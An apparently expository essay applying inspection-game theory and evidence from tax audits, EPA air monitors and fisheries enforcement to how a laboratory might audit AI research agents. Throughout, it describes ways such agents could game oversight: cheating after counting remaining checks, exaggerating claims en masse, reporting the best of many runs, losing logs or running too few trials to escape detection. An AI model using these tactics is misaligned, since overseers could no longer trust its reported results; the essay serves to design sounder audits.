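A laboratory may have to check results as they come in, and the agent may notice each check. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied this problem for arms control in 1962. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalizes his model, in which an inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The agent sees each inspection and knows how many are left. In the simplest version, the agent wants to break the rule once, and the game ends if the inspector catches it.

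An inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and an agent gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. The inspector uses the inspection in the first period with probability p. An agent that breaks the rule immediately gets (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average. An agent that waits can safely break the rule in the second period if the inspection is gone, which has probability p, and otherwise has to comply, so waiting is worth p. The agent is indifferent when 1 − 2p = p, which gives p = 1/3, so the inspector should save the inspection for the second period two times out of three.

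Von Stengel gives a formula for any number of periods and inspections. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of f, the probability of inspecting in the current period is

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = C(n, 0)f^m + C(n, 1)f^(m−1) + … + C(n, m).

Here C(n, i) is again the number of ways to choose i items from n. With one inspection, three periods and f = 9, the inspector uses the inspection in the first, second and third periods with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 10/12. An unused inspection deters the agent in every remaining period, and the heavier the penalty, the more the inspector gains by keeping one in reserve.

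If a detected violation ends the game but carries no further penalty, f is 0 and the formula reduces to m/n. Every set of m periods is then equally likely to be inspected, so the best schedule is an ordinary random sample. This offers limited protection, since with 50 inspections over 1,000 results, an agent that wanted to break the rule ten times would do so undetected 7.6 times on average.

The same schedule is best however many violations the agent intends, provided that each penalty is proportional to what the agent would have gained from the violation. The inspector can therefore follow it despite not knowing how many violations went unnoticed in earlier periods. Von Stengel proves that with any other kind of penalty, the inspector's best choice would depend on that number.

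Von Stengel then allows the inspector to commit. The best schedule to commit to is the same random one, but the agent now complies until the inspections run out and only then breaks the rule. With three periods and one inspection, as before, suppose the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and 0.5 from a detected one, since even a detected violation means that deterrence has failed. The inspector's expected loss without commitment is 0.8 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Commitment lowers it to 0.5 when the penalty is 1 and to 0.17 when the penalty is 9. So the penalty paradox also appears in this longer game, and commitment again removes it.

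The committed inspector still loses something because the inspection sometimes comes early and leaves the agent free to cheat afterwards. A laboratory can avoid this by drawing its sample after the agent has handed in all of the month's work. If it has to check results as they come in, it should try to keep the agent from counting the checks. With 50 checks placed at random among 1,000 results, an average of about 19 results come after the last check, and an agent that has counted all 50 checks can cheat on those results without being inspected.

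### Why an auditor might stop

The weakness of this scheme is that the auditors may not keep their promise. Suppose the laboratory has announced a rate of 11% and the agent has complied all month. The auditors now face 110 days of work in which they expect to find nothing. If another project needs staff, cancelling the checks seems to do no harm. Von Stengel notes that without the power to commit, an inspector who expected compliance would not inspect. An agent that foresees this won't believe the announcement, and the two sides return to an audit rate of 10% and a violation rate of 5%.

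Tax authorities face the same temptation. In *The Tax Compliance Game* (1986), Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde modeled an authority that cannot commit to an audit rate and decides whether to audit after seeing the tax returns. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 taxpayers have high incomes, and that only they can gain by reporting a low one. If an audit costs 1 and finding a false report is worth 20, the authority will audit low reports only if at least one in twenty is false. In equilibrium, about 26 of the 526 low reports will be false.

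Suppose that 400 of the 500 high earners are honest by habit. There are still about 26 false reports, because with any fewer the authority would stop auditing. The other 100 high earners each cheat with a probability of 26%, compared with 5% when all 500 were willing to cheat. A laboratory that audits only when audits seem worth their cost may similarly gain little from having agents that are mostly honest.

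The laboratory can make the promise credible by paying for the audits in advance. If it employs enough auditors for 110 checks a month, and they have no other duties, it saves nothing by cancelling a check. This works only if managers can't borrow the auditors in a busy month. The laboratory also has to estimate the threshold before it hires.

The laboratory could also delegate the audits to someone with stronger reasons to do them. If a detected violation were worth 100 to the auditor instead of 20, the violation rate without commitment would fall from 5% to 1%. But an auditor paid by bounty does badly when everybody complies. In Rauhut and Junker's experiment, the inspector lost 5 points for each inspection of an honest player. Paying auditors for completed checks, whatever they find, would be safer, though someone would then have to make sure the checks are thorough.

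Splitting responsibility for sanctions and detection has its own risks. Friehe and colleagues found weak evidence that people who controlled only the sanction set it lower than people who also controlled the detection probability. Those who controlled only the sanction seem to have expected the enforcer to make up the difference.

A broken promise is easier to notice when the inspection rules are public. Maschler's inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with probabilities that others can verify, and von Stengel suggests writing an inspection frequency and a public randomization device into a treaty. A laboratory could publish its audit rate and use a public lottery number to choose which results to check, as long as the number is drawn after the agent can no longer change its work. If the laboratory also published a list of completed checks, outsiders could confirm that it had made all 110 and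 hadn't picked the easy ones.

Publication also gives the laboratory a reputation to lose, which makes Bianco's point about repeated play important. The laboratory saves 110 by skipping a month of audits. If the agent then stops believing its announcements, the laboratory's monthly cost rises from 110 to 1,000, so skipping is worthwhile only if the laboratory cares very little about the following months. However, an agent that always complies is never penalized and may not notice that the audits have stopped. The risk of losing the agent's trust can deter the laboratory from skipping audits only if the agent learns how many checks took place.

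### Different rates for different claims

The two-player game has one kind of violation and one audit rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an authority that commits to audit rates for many agents making different claims. One of its examples is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. In the model, each agent has a true type, reports a type that may be false, and receives a payment that depends on the report. The authority announces an audit rate for each possible report, and an agent pays a penalty if an audit exposes a false one.

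Suppose that 1,000 research agents each report no improvement, a small improvement or a large one, and receive rewards of 1, 2 or 3. The penalty for a false claim is 10. An agent that found nothing could gain 1 by claiming a small improvement or 2 by claiming a large one. To deter this, the laboratory has to audit small claims at a rate of just over 1/10 and large claims at a rate of just over 2/10. If honest reporting would produce 250 small claims and 50 large ones, the laboratory needs about 25 + 10 = 35 checks.

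A laboratory with 50 checks seems able to manage that when agents are generally honest. But if all 1,000 agents claim a large improvement, the auditors can check at most 5% of the claims. A false claim then yields 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 on average, while an honest agent gets 2 with a small improvement and 1 with none, so no agent gains by being the only one to return to honesty. General honesty and general exaggeration can therefore both be stable with the same budget.

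Das and colleagues judge each audit policy by its worst equilibrium for the authority. By this standard, 50 checks are too few. In their model, everyone making the top claim remains an equilibrium unless the number of checks exceeds the number of agents times the extra payment for the top claim over the next one down, divided by the penalty for a false top claim. Here that threshold is 1,000 × 1/10, or 100 checks. To rule out this equilibrium, the laboratory would need almost three times as many checks as it would use if everyone were honest.

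The worst-equilibrium standard also rules out an audit rate exactly at the threshold. In von Stengel's model, an indifferent agent complies, because otherwise the inspector could make it comply by raising the rate very slightly. Das and colleagues assume instead that indifferent agents do whatever hurts the authority most. In one of their examples, the authority's payoff is 0.25 at a threshold of 25% and almost 1.875 just above it. In practice, both models recommend setting the rate slightly above the threshold.

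The penalty paradox does not arise in Das and colleagues' model because the authority commits to its audit rates. They prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the authority worse off under its best policy. If penalties double, the authority can halve its audit rates without changing any agent's incentives, and it saves the cost of the audits it no longer runs. The best policy doesn't always produce complete honesty, because in some of their simulations the authority does better by tolerating false reports than by paying for enough audits to prevent them.

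Das and colleagues prove that an authority gains nothing over fixed audit rates by waiting for the reports before setting its rates, if it pays for each audit and has no budget limit. The fixed rates can still differ between kinds of claims. Under a policy that waits for the reports, which they call adaptive, a laboratory could audit more heavily in a month with suspiciously many large improvements. The adaptive policies in the theorem respond only to the current reports, so the result does not cover audits that depend on what earlier audits found.

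The proof uses the fact that agents care only about the audit rates they face. Any pattern of reports that an adaptive policy leads to is therefore also an equilibrium if the authority announces the resulting rates in advance. An adaptive policy can still help prevent bad equilibria, for instance if the authority threatens to audit everyone when reports depart from the expected pattern. But this threat is unnecessary, because fixed rates set slightly off the thresholds already leave each agent with a single best reply.

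The theorem requires that the penalty grow proportionally no faster than the payment. If a large improvement earns 1.5 times as much as a small one, the penalty for faking the large one can be at most 1.5 times the penalty for faking the small one. The model also assumes that an audit always exposes a false report, and that there are so many agents that no single agent can noticeably change the overall distribution of reports. Das and colleagues leave finite numbers of agents and imperfect audits to future work.

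A fixed budget changes the comparison because the audit rate then depends on how many claims of each kind come in. In this case, Das and colleagues analyze only adaptive policies. When the budget is large enough, their policy includes a threat to move every check to the top claims if more agents than expected make them. A laboratory with 50 checks has a fixed budget, so it can't rely on the theorem to justify fixed rates.

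The assumption of many independent agents also fits taxpayers better than research agents. A thousand taxpayers would have to coordinate to switch from honesty to general exaggeration. A laboratory may be running a thousand copies of one model, which are likely to respond alike to the same incentives. A single update could also change how they all behave. The laboratory therefore has more reason than a tax office to plan for the worst equilibrium.

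## Whether tax audits deter: the evidence from random audits

The threshold formula from the inspection game is easy to compare with real tax enforcement, because the law sets the penalty and the gain from evading is the unpaid tax. Some tax authorities also audit a random sample of returns, so economists can measure how an audit changes what people report afterwards. According to the formula, authorities audit far too few returns to deter evasion, yet most people pay most of what they owe.

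### The threshold for a taxpayer

The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in 1972. In its simplest form, a taxpayer who hides £1 of tax keeps it if no audit finds it. If an audit does find it, the taxpayer pays the £1 and a fine of θ for each pound evaded. The gain g is therefore 1 and the penalty f is θ, so by the formula for the deterrence threshold, evasion pays on average when the audit rate p satisfies

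p < 1 / (1 + θ).

A fine of 75% gives a threshold of 1/1.75, or about 57%. A fine of 100%, the British maximum, lowers it to 50%.

Actual audit rates are far below this. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied British self-assessment returns, which come mainly from people whose tax an employer can't simply deduct. Between 1999 and 2009 the tax authority audited 2.8% of these returns because they looked risky and another 0.04% at random. At an audit rate of 2.8%, the fine would have to be about 35 times the evaded tax to deter evasion.

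Risk aversion doesn't close the gap, because in this model even cautious taxpayers evade some tax whenever the audit rate is below the threshold. They evade less than bold taxpayers, but a small enough bet at good odds is still worth taking.

The model therefore predicts that nearly every self-assessment taxpayer will cheat. But when British auditors checked returns at random, more than half were correct. Another 11% contained errors that left no tax unpaid, and 36% understated the tax owed. Most of the underpayments were small. The 4% of underpayers who owed more than £10,000 in unpaid tax accounted for over 42% of the total.

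### Income that somebody else reports

Many people may pay because they are honest, and many others because they cannot cheat without the authority noticing. Employers, banks and pension funds report to tax authorities what they have paid people, which economists call third-party reporting, and a computer can compare those figures with every return. An employee who leaves out half a year's wages is therefore almost certain to be caught, even if human auditors examine only one return in a hundred.

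Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, tested this explanation with the Danish tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of over 40,000 taxpayers and left the rest unaudited. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties reported, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported.

Advani and colleagues set the Danish figures beside comparable ones from the British random audits.

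| Kind of income | Share of income missing, Denmark | Share of income missing, UK | Taxpayers misreporting it, Denmark | Taxpayers misreporting it, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 28.5% |

In both countries, far more self-employment income than wages goes unreported. This doesn't prove that third-party reports cause the difference, since people who want to cheat may prefer to work for themselves. But the Danish audits raised self-reported income the following year and did not raise income reported by third parties, where there was little left to correct.

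The British figures fit the explanation less well. More than a quarter of the taxpayers with employment income reported it incorrectly, even though employers report wages. Across all kinds of income, Advani and colleagues found that third-party reporting predicted how much people misreported but not whether they did. Some of these errors probably come from confusion, which computer matching of returns against third-party reports can correct but may not prevent.

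Kleven and colleagues extended the Allingham–Sandmo model by letting the chance of detection rise with the amount hidden. Suppose the fine equals the tax evaded, and each £1,000 of hidden tax adds two percentage points to the chance of detection. Hiding £10,000 of tax then carries a 20% chance of detection and gains £6,000 on average. Hiding £15,000 gains the same. The taxpayer does best by hiding £12,500, where the chance of detection is 25%, half the 50% threshold at which evasion stops being profitable on average. Hiding more would lower the average gain because it would also put the first £12,500 at greater risk. For most people, the chance of detection rises sharply towards 100% once they start hiding wages, so they stop short of doing so.

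A laboratory's nearest equivalent to the employer's report is the log that its computing cluster writes for every run. Software can check every number an agent reports against the log at very little cost. Human auditors can then use their 50 checks on questions that can't be settled from a log, such as whether the agent tuned a rival method as carefully as its own. If agents behave at all like taxpayers, most of the remaining misreporting will concern those questions.

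### What people report after an audit

Random audits let economists see whether an audit changes later behavior. Tax authorities usually audit people they suspect, who may differ from everyone else in ways that also affect what they report next year, and random selection removes this problem.

The British tax authority selected over 53,000 returns at random, and its staff had time to audit about two-thirds of them. Advani and colleagues compared the selected taxpayers with others who could have been selected in the same year but weren't, and adjusted for the audits that never took place. The average audit recovered about £830 directly. It also raised the tax that the person reported over the next five years by a total of £1,230, about 1.5 times the amount recovered directly. This effect peaked two years after the audited year and had almost disappeared by the eighth. The peak came late partly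 because many people had filed their next return before the audit began. In the published version of *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), the change in reporting accounts for 60% to 65% of the revenue from an audit.

The authority didn't tell people that it had chosen them at random, so they might have concluded that something in their return looked suspicious and that the authority would keep watching them. But the US tax authority does tell taxpayers when an audit is random, and Advani and colleagues note that DeBacker and co-authors found almost the same ratio there in 2018.

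Advani and colleagues compared people who had just been audited with people who would be audited later, with the same outcome. Those who had underpaid became 18 percentage points more likely to report more tax than they had before the audit. People whose returns were correct didn't change what they reported, so audits evidently don't frighten people into paying more than they owe.

Advani and colleagues considered three reasons why people who had made errors might report more after an audit. If they had learned that fines were heavier than they thought, the increase should be permanent. If they expected closer scrutiny for a while, the increase should fade equally fast for every kind of income. If the audit had given the authority information, the increase should last longest for steady income, because the authority can easily spot a false figure by comparing it with the previous year's true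 one.

The data fit the third explanation best. Six years after the peak, the increase in reported pension income was still about 80% of its highest level. For dividends and self-employment income, the increase was close to zero after three years. These estimates are noisy, so Advani and colleagues also compared different kinds of income received by the same people. In eight out of ten comparisons, the increase faded faster for the less steady kind, which would happen by chance about 5.5% of the time. If this explanation is right, the audits made cheating harder but did not make people more afraid to cheat.

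In a laboratory, this effect would depend on how much the agent's work repeats. Suppose the agent reports that a standard comparison method scores 55%, and an audit shows that it scores 62%. The auditors can then spot the same understatement in every later result that uses this method. But if they find a bug in the code for a single experiment, they learn little about next month's experiments. Most new research repeats little, so it is more like self-employment income, which varies from year to year, than like a pension, which is stable.

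In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues found a larger effect in random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. Audited people later paid more tax, and the increase was worth at least three times what the audit first raised. This ratio was similar for rich and poor. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025), from the same project, report that all audits of tax returns for 2010 to 2014 initially raised $2.17 for each dollar spent. At a ratio of three, the later payments would add about $6.50. They estimate a total return of more than $12 per dollar for taxpayers in the top tenth by income, compared with $5 for those in the bottom half.

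These totals combine taxpayers' later response to random audits with the initial revenue from ordinary audits, most of which target people the IRS suspects of evasion. If those people respond less to an audit than the average taxpayer does, the totals are too high.

All of these studies measure what people reported, not whether it was true. A trader who reports £300 more tax after an audit may still be hiding £2,000. Advani and colleagues couldn't measure compliance directly because the tax authority had re-audited too few people.

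### Audits without penalties

The threshold formula implies that an audit with no penalty should deter nobody unless it is certain to happen. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) studies a Norwegian program that came close to this case.

Norwegian taxpayers receive a return that the tax authority has already filled in, mostly from third-party reports. They can add further costs, such as a home office, under a heading called "Other deductions". Between 2009 and 2011 the authority audited a random tenth or so of the people who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner under this heading. Hebous and colleagues compared 3,476 audited taxpayers with 26,775 it had not audited. About 36% of the audited taxpayers could not justify their claims. They had to pay the missing tax, but only 1.5% of them received a fine.

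These people nevertheless claimed less in later years. The reduction was 12% of the average claim in the first year after the audit and 5% in the fifth. Taxpayers who had passed the audit showed no significant change.

Hebous and colleagues argue that people had at least partly learned the rules. Taxpayers who failed the audit didn't look like practiced evaders. In other years they had claimed less than those who passed, and only 14% of them were self-employed, compared with 25% of those who passed. The audit also had no visible effect on the income they reported elsewhere in the return, whereas fear of the tax authority would presumably have made them more careful about that too.

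But being caught can be unpleasant even without a fine. A later version of *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* suggests that any deterrence came mainly from being caught doing wrong. People may also dislike having to look for receipts. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2021), in *Does perceived risk of future audits explain the behavioral effects*, compared postal audits with letters that only encouraged people to recheck their deductions. Both reduced deductions, including in the following year. The letters may have served as a reminder or as a hint that someone was watching, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

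A laboratory can use the finding without settling this question. If an agent misunderstands what counts as a fair comparison, auditors can explain the mistake and expect some improvement, even if they cannot penalize the agent. It is much less clear that an explanation would change the behavior of an agent that already knows the rule.

### Mistakes and deliberate evasion

Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, used data from more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed Danes between 2006 and 2017. Danish tax officers record how serious each case of non-compliance is, and Christiansen used these records to try to separate people who had cheated from people who had made mistakes. Within each group, Christiansen compared the tax payments of people who had already been audited with those of people whose audits were still to come.

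Over the five years after an audit, the unintentional group paid extra tax equal to 340% of the amount the audit had added to their bill. In the intentional group, payments rose immediately by 38% of the added amount, which Christiansen attributes to rules that let people defer tax, but there was almost no lasting effect.

This is the most important result in the literature for anyone who hopes audits will deter strategic agents, but it depends on officers' judgments of intent, which they can't observe. Christiansen describes the classification as reflecting a taxpayer's perceived willingness to comply with the rules, which isn't quite the same as intent. Suppose two traders have both hidden cash sales on purpose. One apologizes and produces the missing records, and the other argues for months. If the officer treats the first case as a misunderstanding, the "unintentional" group will include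 a deliberate evader who has already decided to behave better. The groups' later payments would then differ partly because the officers had sorted people by how ready they were to change.

Random mistakes by the officers would instead make the two groups look more alike than they are, by putting some evaders in the unintentional group and some confused people in the intentional one. The officers' errors would therefore undermine the finding only if they were related to how people would later behave. That seems likely to some degree, but it would take a lot of such errors to produce a gap between 340% and almost nothing.

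The officers could also classify evasion only if they found it, so the intentional group leaves out evaders who hid income well enough to pass the audit. It includes only those whom an officer caught and recognized as evaders, and they may be less skilled or more stubborn than other evaders.

Evidence from other countries is harder to reconcile with the finding. In Britain, both people who received a penalty and people who had made errors without receiving one responded to an audit. Penalties should be more common among deliberate evaders, but they're an imperfect measure of intent because British taxpayers can also receive them for carelessness. Pagani, Mazzolini and Santoro, in *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, found a lasting increase in reported income after ordinary Italian audits. In Finland, according to the research institute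 VATT, firms reported over 10% more profit immediately after a risk-based audit, and their reported profits stayed higher for five years. If these audits mostly reached deliberate evaders, at least some evaders respond, but many of the people and firms the authorities suspected may only have been careless. The Italian and Finnish comparisons are also weaker than those from random audits because the authorities chose whom to audit.

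Christiansen's later work also complicates the result. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Tobias Gabel Christiansen defends his PhD thesis at the Department of Economics*, a second study found that self-employed Danes and small-business owners were using mobile payments between individuals to conceal income. The tax authority's announcement that it had access to the payment data had little effect. When it combined the announcement with audits, non-compliant taxpayers made significantly fewer transfers. They may have begun to report the income or gone back to cash, in which case their tax payments would not have risen.

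### Why one audit might not change an evader's mind

Deliberate evaders may still be possible to deter even if Christiansen is right, because the Allingham–Sandmo model predicts the Danish result for evaders who already know the audit rate and the fine. Suppose the audit rate is 3% and the fine equals the tax. Evading £1 of tax then gains £0.97 − £0.03 = £0.94 on average. An audit this year costs the evader money but doesn't change next year's audit rate or fine, so a well-informed evader would still gain £0.94 on average by evading £1 next year and has no reason to change.

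The people who improved had been filling in the form wrongly without knowing it, and an audit corrected that. To change the behavior of a well-informed evader, the authority has to audit more often, fine more heavily or get information that makes lies easier to detect. The Danish study measures what happens after one audit at a given audit rate, not what would happen if the rate rose from 3% to 60%.

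If a laboratory's auditors find flaws, explain them to the agent and then see fewer, the audits may have corrected honest mistakes without deterring deliberate misreporting. An agent that deliberately reports its best run out of twenty could still be doing so. The improvement would be real and might justify the cost of the audits, but it would be no reason to trust the agent in cases where it gains by misreporting.

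Christiansen concludes that the Danish authority could raise 87% more revenue by auditing the people most likely to respond than by auditing the least compliant, once later payments are counted. Christiansen recognizes that this would move audits from evaders to people who are trying to obey the law, which may strike taxpayers as unfair and damage compliance more widely. Letters explaining common mistakes might achieve much of the improvement at lower cost. Another objection is that if the authority stopped auditing deliberate evaders because they don't respond, other potential evaders would learn that they no longer risked an audit.

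### Relaxing after an audit

An audit could also make people comply less. Someone who has just had one may think another is unlikely for a while. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who hid in fresh craters because they mistakenly believed that another shell was less likely to land there. If a tax authority draws a new random sample every year, a recent audit doesn't make another one less likely.

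Maciejovsky and co-authors in 2007 and Kastlunger and co-authors in 2009 found that students playing tax games in the laboratory reported less honestly immediately after an audit. The students may have expected not to be audited again soon, but they may also have wanted to win back the money they had just lost. Choo and co-authors ran experiments with actual taxpayers in 2013 and found no such fall in compliance.

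Field evidence mostly counts against the effect. Advani and colleagues found no sign of it in Britain, either overall or among people whose returns were correct. Postal audits may be an exception. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) found that postal audits in the United States sometimes reduced later compliance, while face-to-face audits generally raised it.

Taxpayers could also become less compliant because they cheated, passed an audit, and learned that the auditor can miss things. Hebous and colleagues call a loss of compliance after an audit the "approval effect", and looked for it among the Norwegians whose deductions had passed. In their main estimates, these people claimed about 400 kroner less in the following year, with a margin of error of roughly 1,200. The data are therefore consistent with an increase of up to about 800 kroner, or 4% of the average claim, but not much more.

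They also compared these taxpayers with unaudited people who had closely similar characteristics, and found that the audited group claimed more in all six years after the audit. Only the sixth-year difference, about 1,660 kroner, was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. This is weak evidence that taxpayers relaxed after being audited.

Averaging over everyone who passed also makes it hard to detect a change among people whose false claims the auditor missed. Most of those who passed were presumably honest and had no reason to change. Suppose one in twenty had made a false claim, and each of them then claimed another 5,000 kroner a year. The average for the whole group would rise by only 250 kroner, which neither set of estimates could distinguish from zero. A laboratory could run a better test than a tax authority can by planting known flaws, letting some of them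 pass an audit, and checking whether the agent produces more of the same kind afterwards.

### The people nobody audited

Tax researchers distinguish an audit's specific effect, on the person audited, from its general effect, on everyone else. The studies of random audits compare audited taxpayers with unaudited ones, so they measure only the specific effect. If an audit program deterred both groups equally, this comparison would show no effect.

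To measure the general effect, researchers need the audit rate itself to vary. *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), an IRS working paper, uses the decline in American audits after budget cuts. The overall rate fell from 1% in 2008 to 0.5% in 2014, but it fell by almost 80% for one group with incomes between $200,000 and $1 million and rose by 12% for a group with small earnings from self-employment. A separate program of random audits recorded how much people in each group misreported, including people who would not normally have attracted an auditor's attention.

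Plumley and colleagues related this misreporting to the audit rate three years earlier, assuming that news of a change takes time to spread. They estimate that $1 spent on audits brings in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from the general population. The estimated returns were higher in the later years, after audit rates had dropped steeply, so deep cuts may do disproportionate damage.

This is weaker evidence than a random experiment. The IRS didn't choose at random which groups to audit less, and the recession and other changes after 2008 could have affected some groups more than others. The three-year lag makes it less likely that misreporting drove the audit rate, but it can't rule out every other explanation. The highest estimate is also four times the lowest. Earlier American studies put the general effect at two to eleven times the direct revenue, and two found mixed evidence.

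The threshold formula does not explain why these estimates are so large. With a fine of 75%, evading $1 of tax gains about 98 cents on average at an audit rate of 1%, and about 99 cents at 0.5%. A well-informed evader would hardly notice the difference. If the estimates are even roughly right, many taxpayers must be responding to something other than the average audit rate.

Taxpayers probably don't know the audit rate. Plumley and colleagues review several ways people form an impression of it. Professional tax preparers follow audit rates and adjust their advice, and people who share a preparer with someone the IRS has audited or visited tend to comply more. In one study, people were more likely to stop evading a tax after their neighbors received letters about it. Another found that responses to enforcement were stronger in US ZIP codes with more social connections between them. But studies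 of letters shaming people for unpaid tax found mixed effects or none.

A research agent may have no such sources. If a laboratory runs a thousand copies of a model and each begins its task without memory of earlier tasks, the others learn nothing from an audit of one copy. The laboratory would have to put the audit rate in their instructions or let audit results affect the model's training. An announcement alone may not be enough, because in the Danish mobile payments case people changed their behavior only when audits accompanied the announcement.

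## Predictable checks and what agents learn from being audited

A research agent that remembers its audits, or is trained on their results, can learn about the auditors as well as the rules. It might learn their schedule (which items they will check, or when), their selection rule (what makes them more likely to pick an item), and the blind spots of the check (flaws they can look straight at without noticing).

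A private draw hides which results will be checked, but an agent can still learn which kinds of results are checked most often and which errors the checks miss. Suppose the laboratory makes 50 checks a month, privately drawing 20 from the 100 results with the largest reported effects and 30 from the other 900. After a few months the agent may notice that large effects attract more checks and start reporting smaller ones. If the auditors read the code but never run it, the agent may also learn that they don't catch errors that appear only in a rerun. Drawing new random numbers every month doesn't help with either problem.

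### Air monitors with a public calendar

Some of the best evidence on predictable schedules comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on small particles in outdoor air. If a county exceeds them, its factories face stricter permits and its state can lose highway funding. Many monitoring stations use filters that a technician must collect by hand, so the EPA lets them run on one day in three or one day in six. For years it published the dates online in advance.

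Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Near 1,193 sites where monitors ran every sixth day between 2001 and 2013, the air contained 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The working week can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on a different weekday each time, and there is no reason for the weather to follow that cycle either.

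The gap appeared only where somebody had a reason to create it. Zou found none around stations that ran every day or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit. When agencies retired a station, the gap around it closed, even though the national calendar continued. The gap was over 7% when the previous month's readings had exceeded the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

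Local governments as well as factory managers seem to have responded to the monitoring schedule. Many local governments issue "Action Day" warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. These warnings were 10% more likely on monitored days, though the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data.

Polluters apparently didn't move their emissions from monitored days to unmonitored ones. After a station retired, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. So the monitors had made the air cleaner one day in six, but their readings misled the EPA about the other five. If a 7% gap lasted all year, a county with 15.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter on unmonitored days would record about 14.5 and meet the limit of 15 that applied at the time. A predictable check can therefore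 deter violations on the days it covers and still be useless for estimating how common they are overall.

Running the monitors more often may help. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3% at stations that ran every third day, which was not statistically significant. The gap was significant, however, at the stations in this group that were far from any daily monitor.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reached a partly different result. In modeled data for 2014 to 2020, pollution was on average about 9% higher when stations on the one-in-three schedule were offline, and about 4% higher when daily stations were offline. The results for one-in-six stations were inconclusive. When the inspectors analyzed each site separately for 2016 to 2020, they found significantly worse air on offline days at 35.70% of the 423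 intermittent sites but only 3.61% of the 609 daily ones.

The gap at daily stations, which have no scheduled days off, may come from maintenance and repairs. Stations go offline for this work, and the local agency decides when to do some of it. The inspectors point out that an agency could book maintenance for a day when it expects bad air, though they did not identify any agency that had. A research agent might similarly fail to save its logs for the runs that matter most. Auditors who draw a result with missing logs should rerun the experiment or count the result as flawed, because drawing a replacement would let agents avoid checks by losing their logs.

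The watchdog's figures are weaker evidence than Zou's. The inspectors compared offline days with online days without adjusting for other differences or excluding wildfires and other unusual events. The modeled data also draw partly on the monitors' own readings, so whether a monitor was running can affect them. The inspectors say their analysis does not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses with the inspectors.

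The EPA nevertheless agreed to stop posting the calendar, and since December 2024 it has released the dates only to agencies and others who need them. This helps only a little, because the monitors still follow a fixed cycle and anyone who learns one date can work out the rest by counting forward every three or six days. Local agencies still get the calendar because they run the monitors, and in Zou's data their warnings followed it. The EPA keeps the cycle because random visits by technicians would cost more. An AI laboratory doesn't have that problem, because finished results stay on disk and can be checked at any time.

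The second remedy seems more promising. The EPA agreed to build a screening tool to find stations that may be underreporting, and the inspectors had recommended basing it on pollution measurements from other sources. A firm that changes its behavior only when the monitor is on can't easily hide its emissions from a satellite the rest of the time.

### A random schedule that the agent can see

Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested the same problem in a simulation, described in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. In each of twelve rounds, a company reports a number between 0 and 1, such as a measure of how well its content moderation works. An auditor checks some of the rounds and flags any report that differs from the true value by more than a margin for statistical noise. The data are entirely synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose settings to bring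 out each kind of evasion and did not fit them to any company's records.

In one strategy, the company knows which rounds the auditor will check. It reports honestly in those rounds and adds five percentage points in all the others. None of the five audit policies ever detected this. One policy chose its four rounds at random, but this made no difference because it then disclosed them to the company.

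Burnat and Davidson then kept the random draw private. A company that exaggerated in every round was caught after 1.3 rounds on average. One that guessed which four of the twelve rounds would be audited, and reported honestly only in those, was caught after 2.1. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs of the simulation. The guessing company had only a 1 in 495 chance of escaping, because it had to pick all four audited rounds correctly. But a company that exaggerated in a single round would escape two times out of three. The simulation includes no gains or penalties, so it doesn't show which of these strategies a real company would choose.

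One of the audit policies begins with two scheduled checks and audits every later round if either check finds a large enough discrepancy. A company that knows the two dates reports honestly on both, so the extra audits never start. Making audits depend on earlier findings therefore doesn't protect the auditor if the company can predict the first checks.

In the simulation, a company can also escape detection by basing its report on fewer people, even if the auditor checks every round. When a reported figure of 50% is based on 1,000 people, the auditor allows about three points for noise and can detect a five-point exaggeration. With only 100 people, the allowance is almost ten points, so the same exaggeration goes undetected. Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to flag any report that uses fewer than 500 people, though this also flags honest companies with small samples. A research agent could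 exploit the same weakness by running three trials when it could have run thirty, and a laboratory could respond by setting a minimum number of trials.

### Selling illegal fish in Chile

A field experiment in Chile tested what happens when real people can learn both the schedule of inspections and their blind spots. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and badly overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries service to vary how it enforced the ban in 2015. Most hake reaches consumers through outdoor markets, where groups of vendors rotate between neighborhoods on fixed days. The experiment covered 106 of these groups, called circuits.

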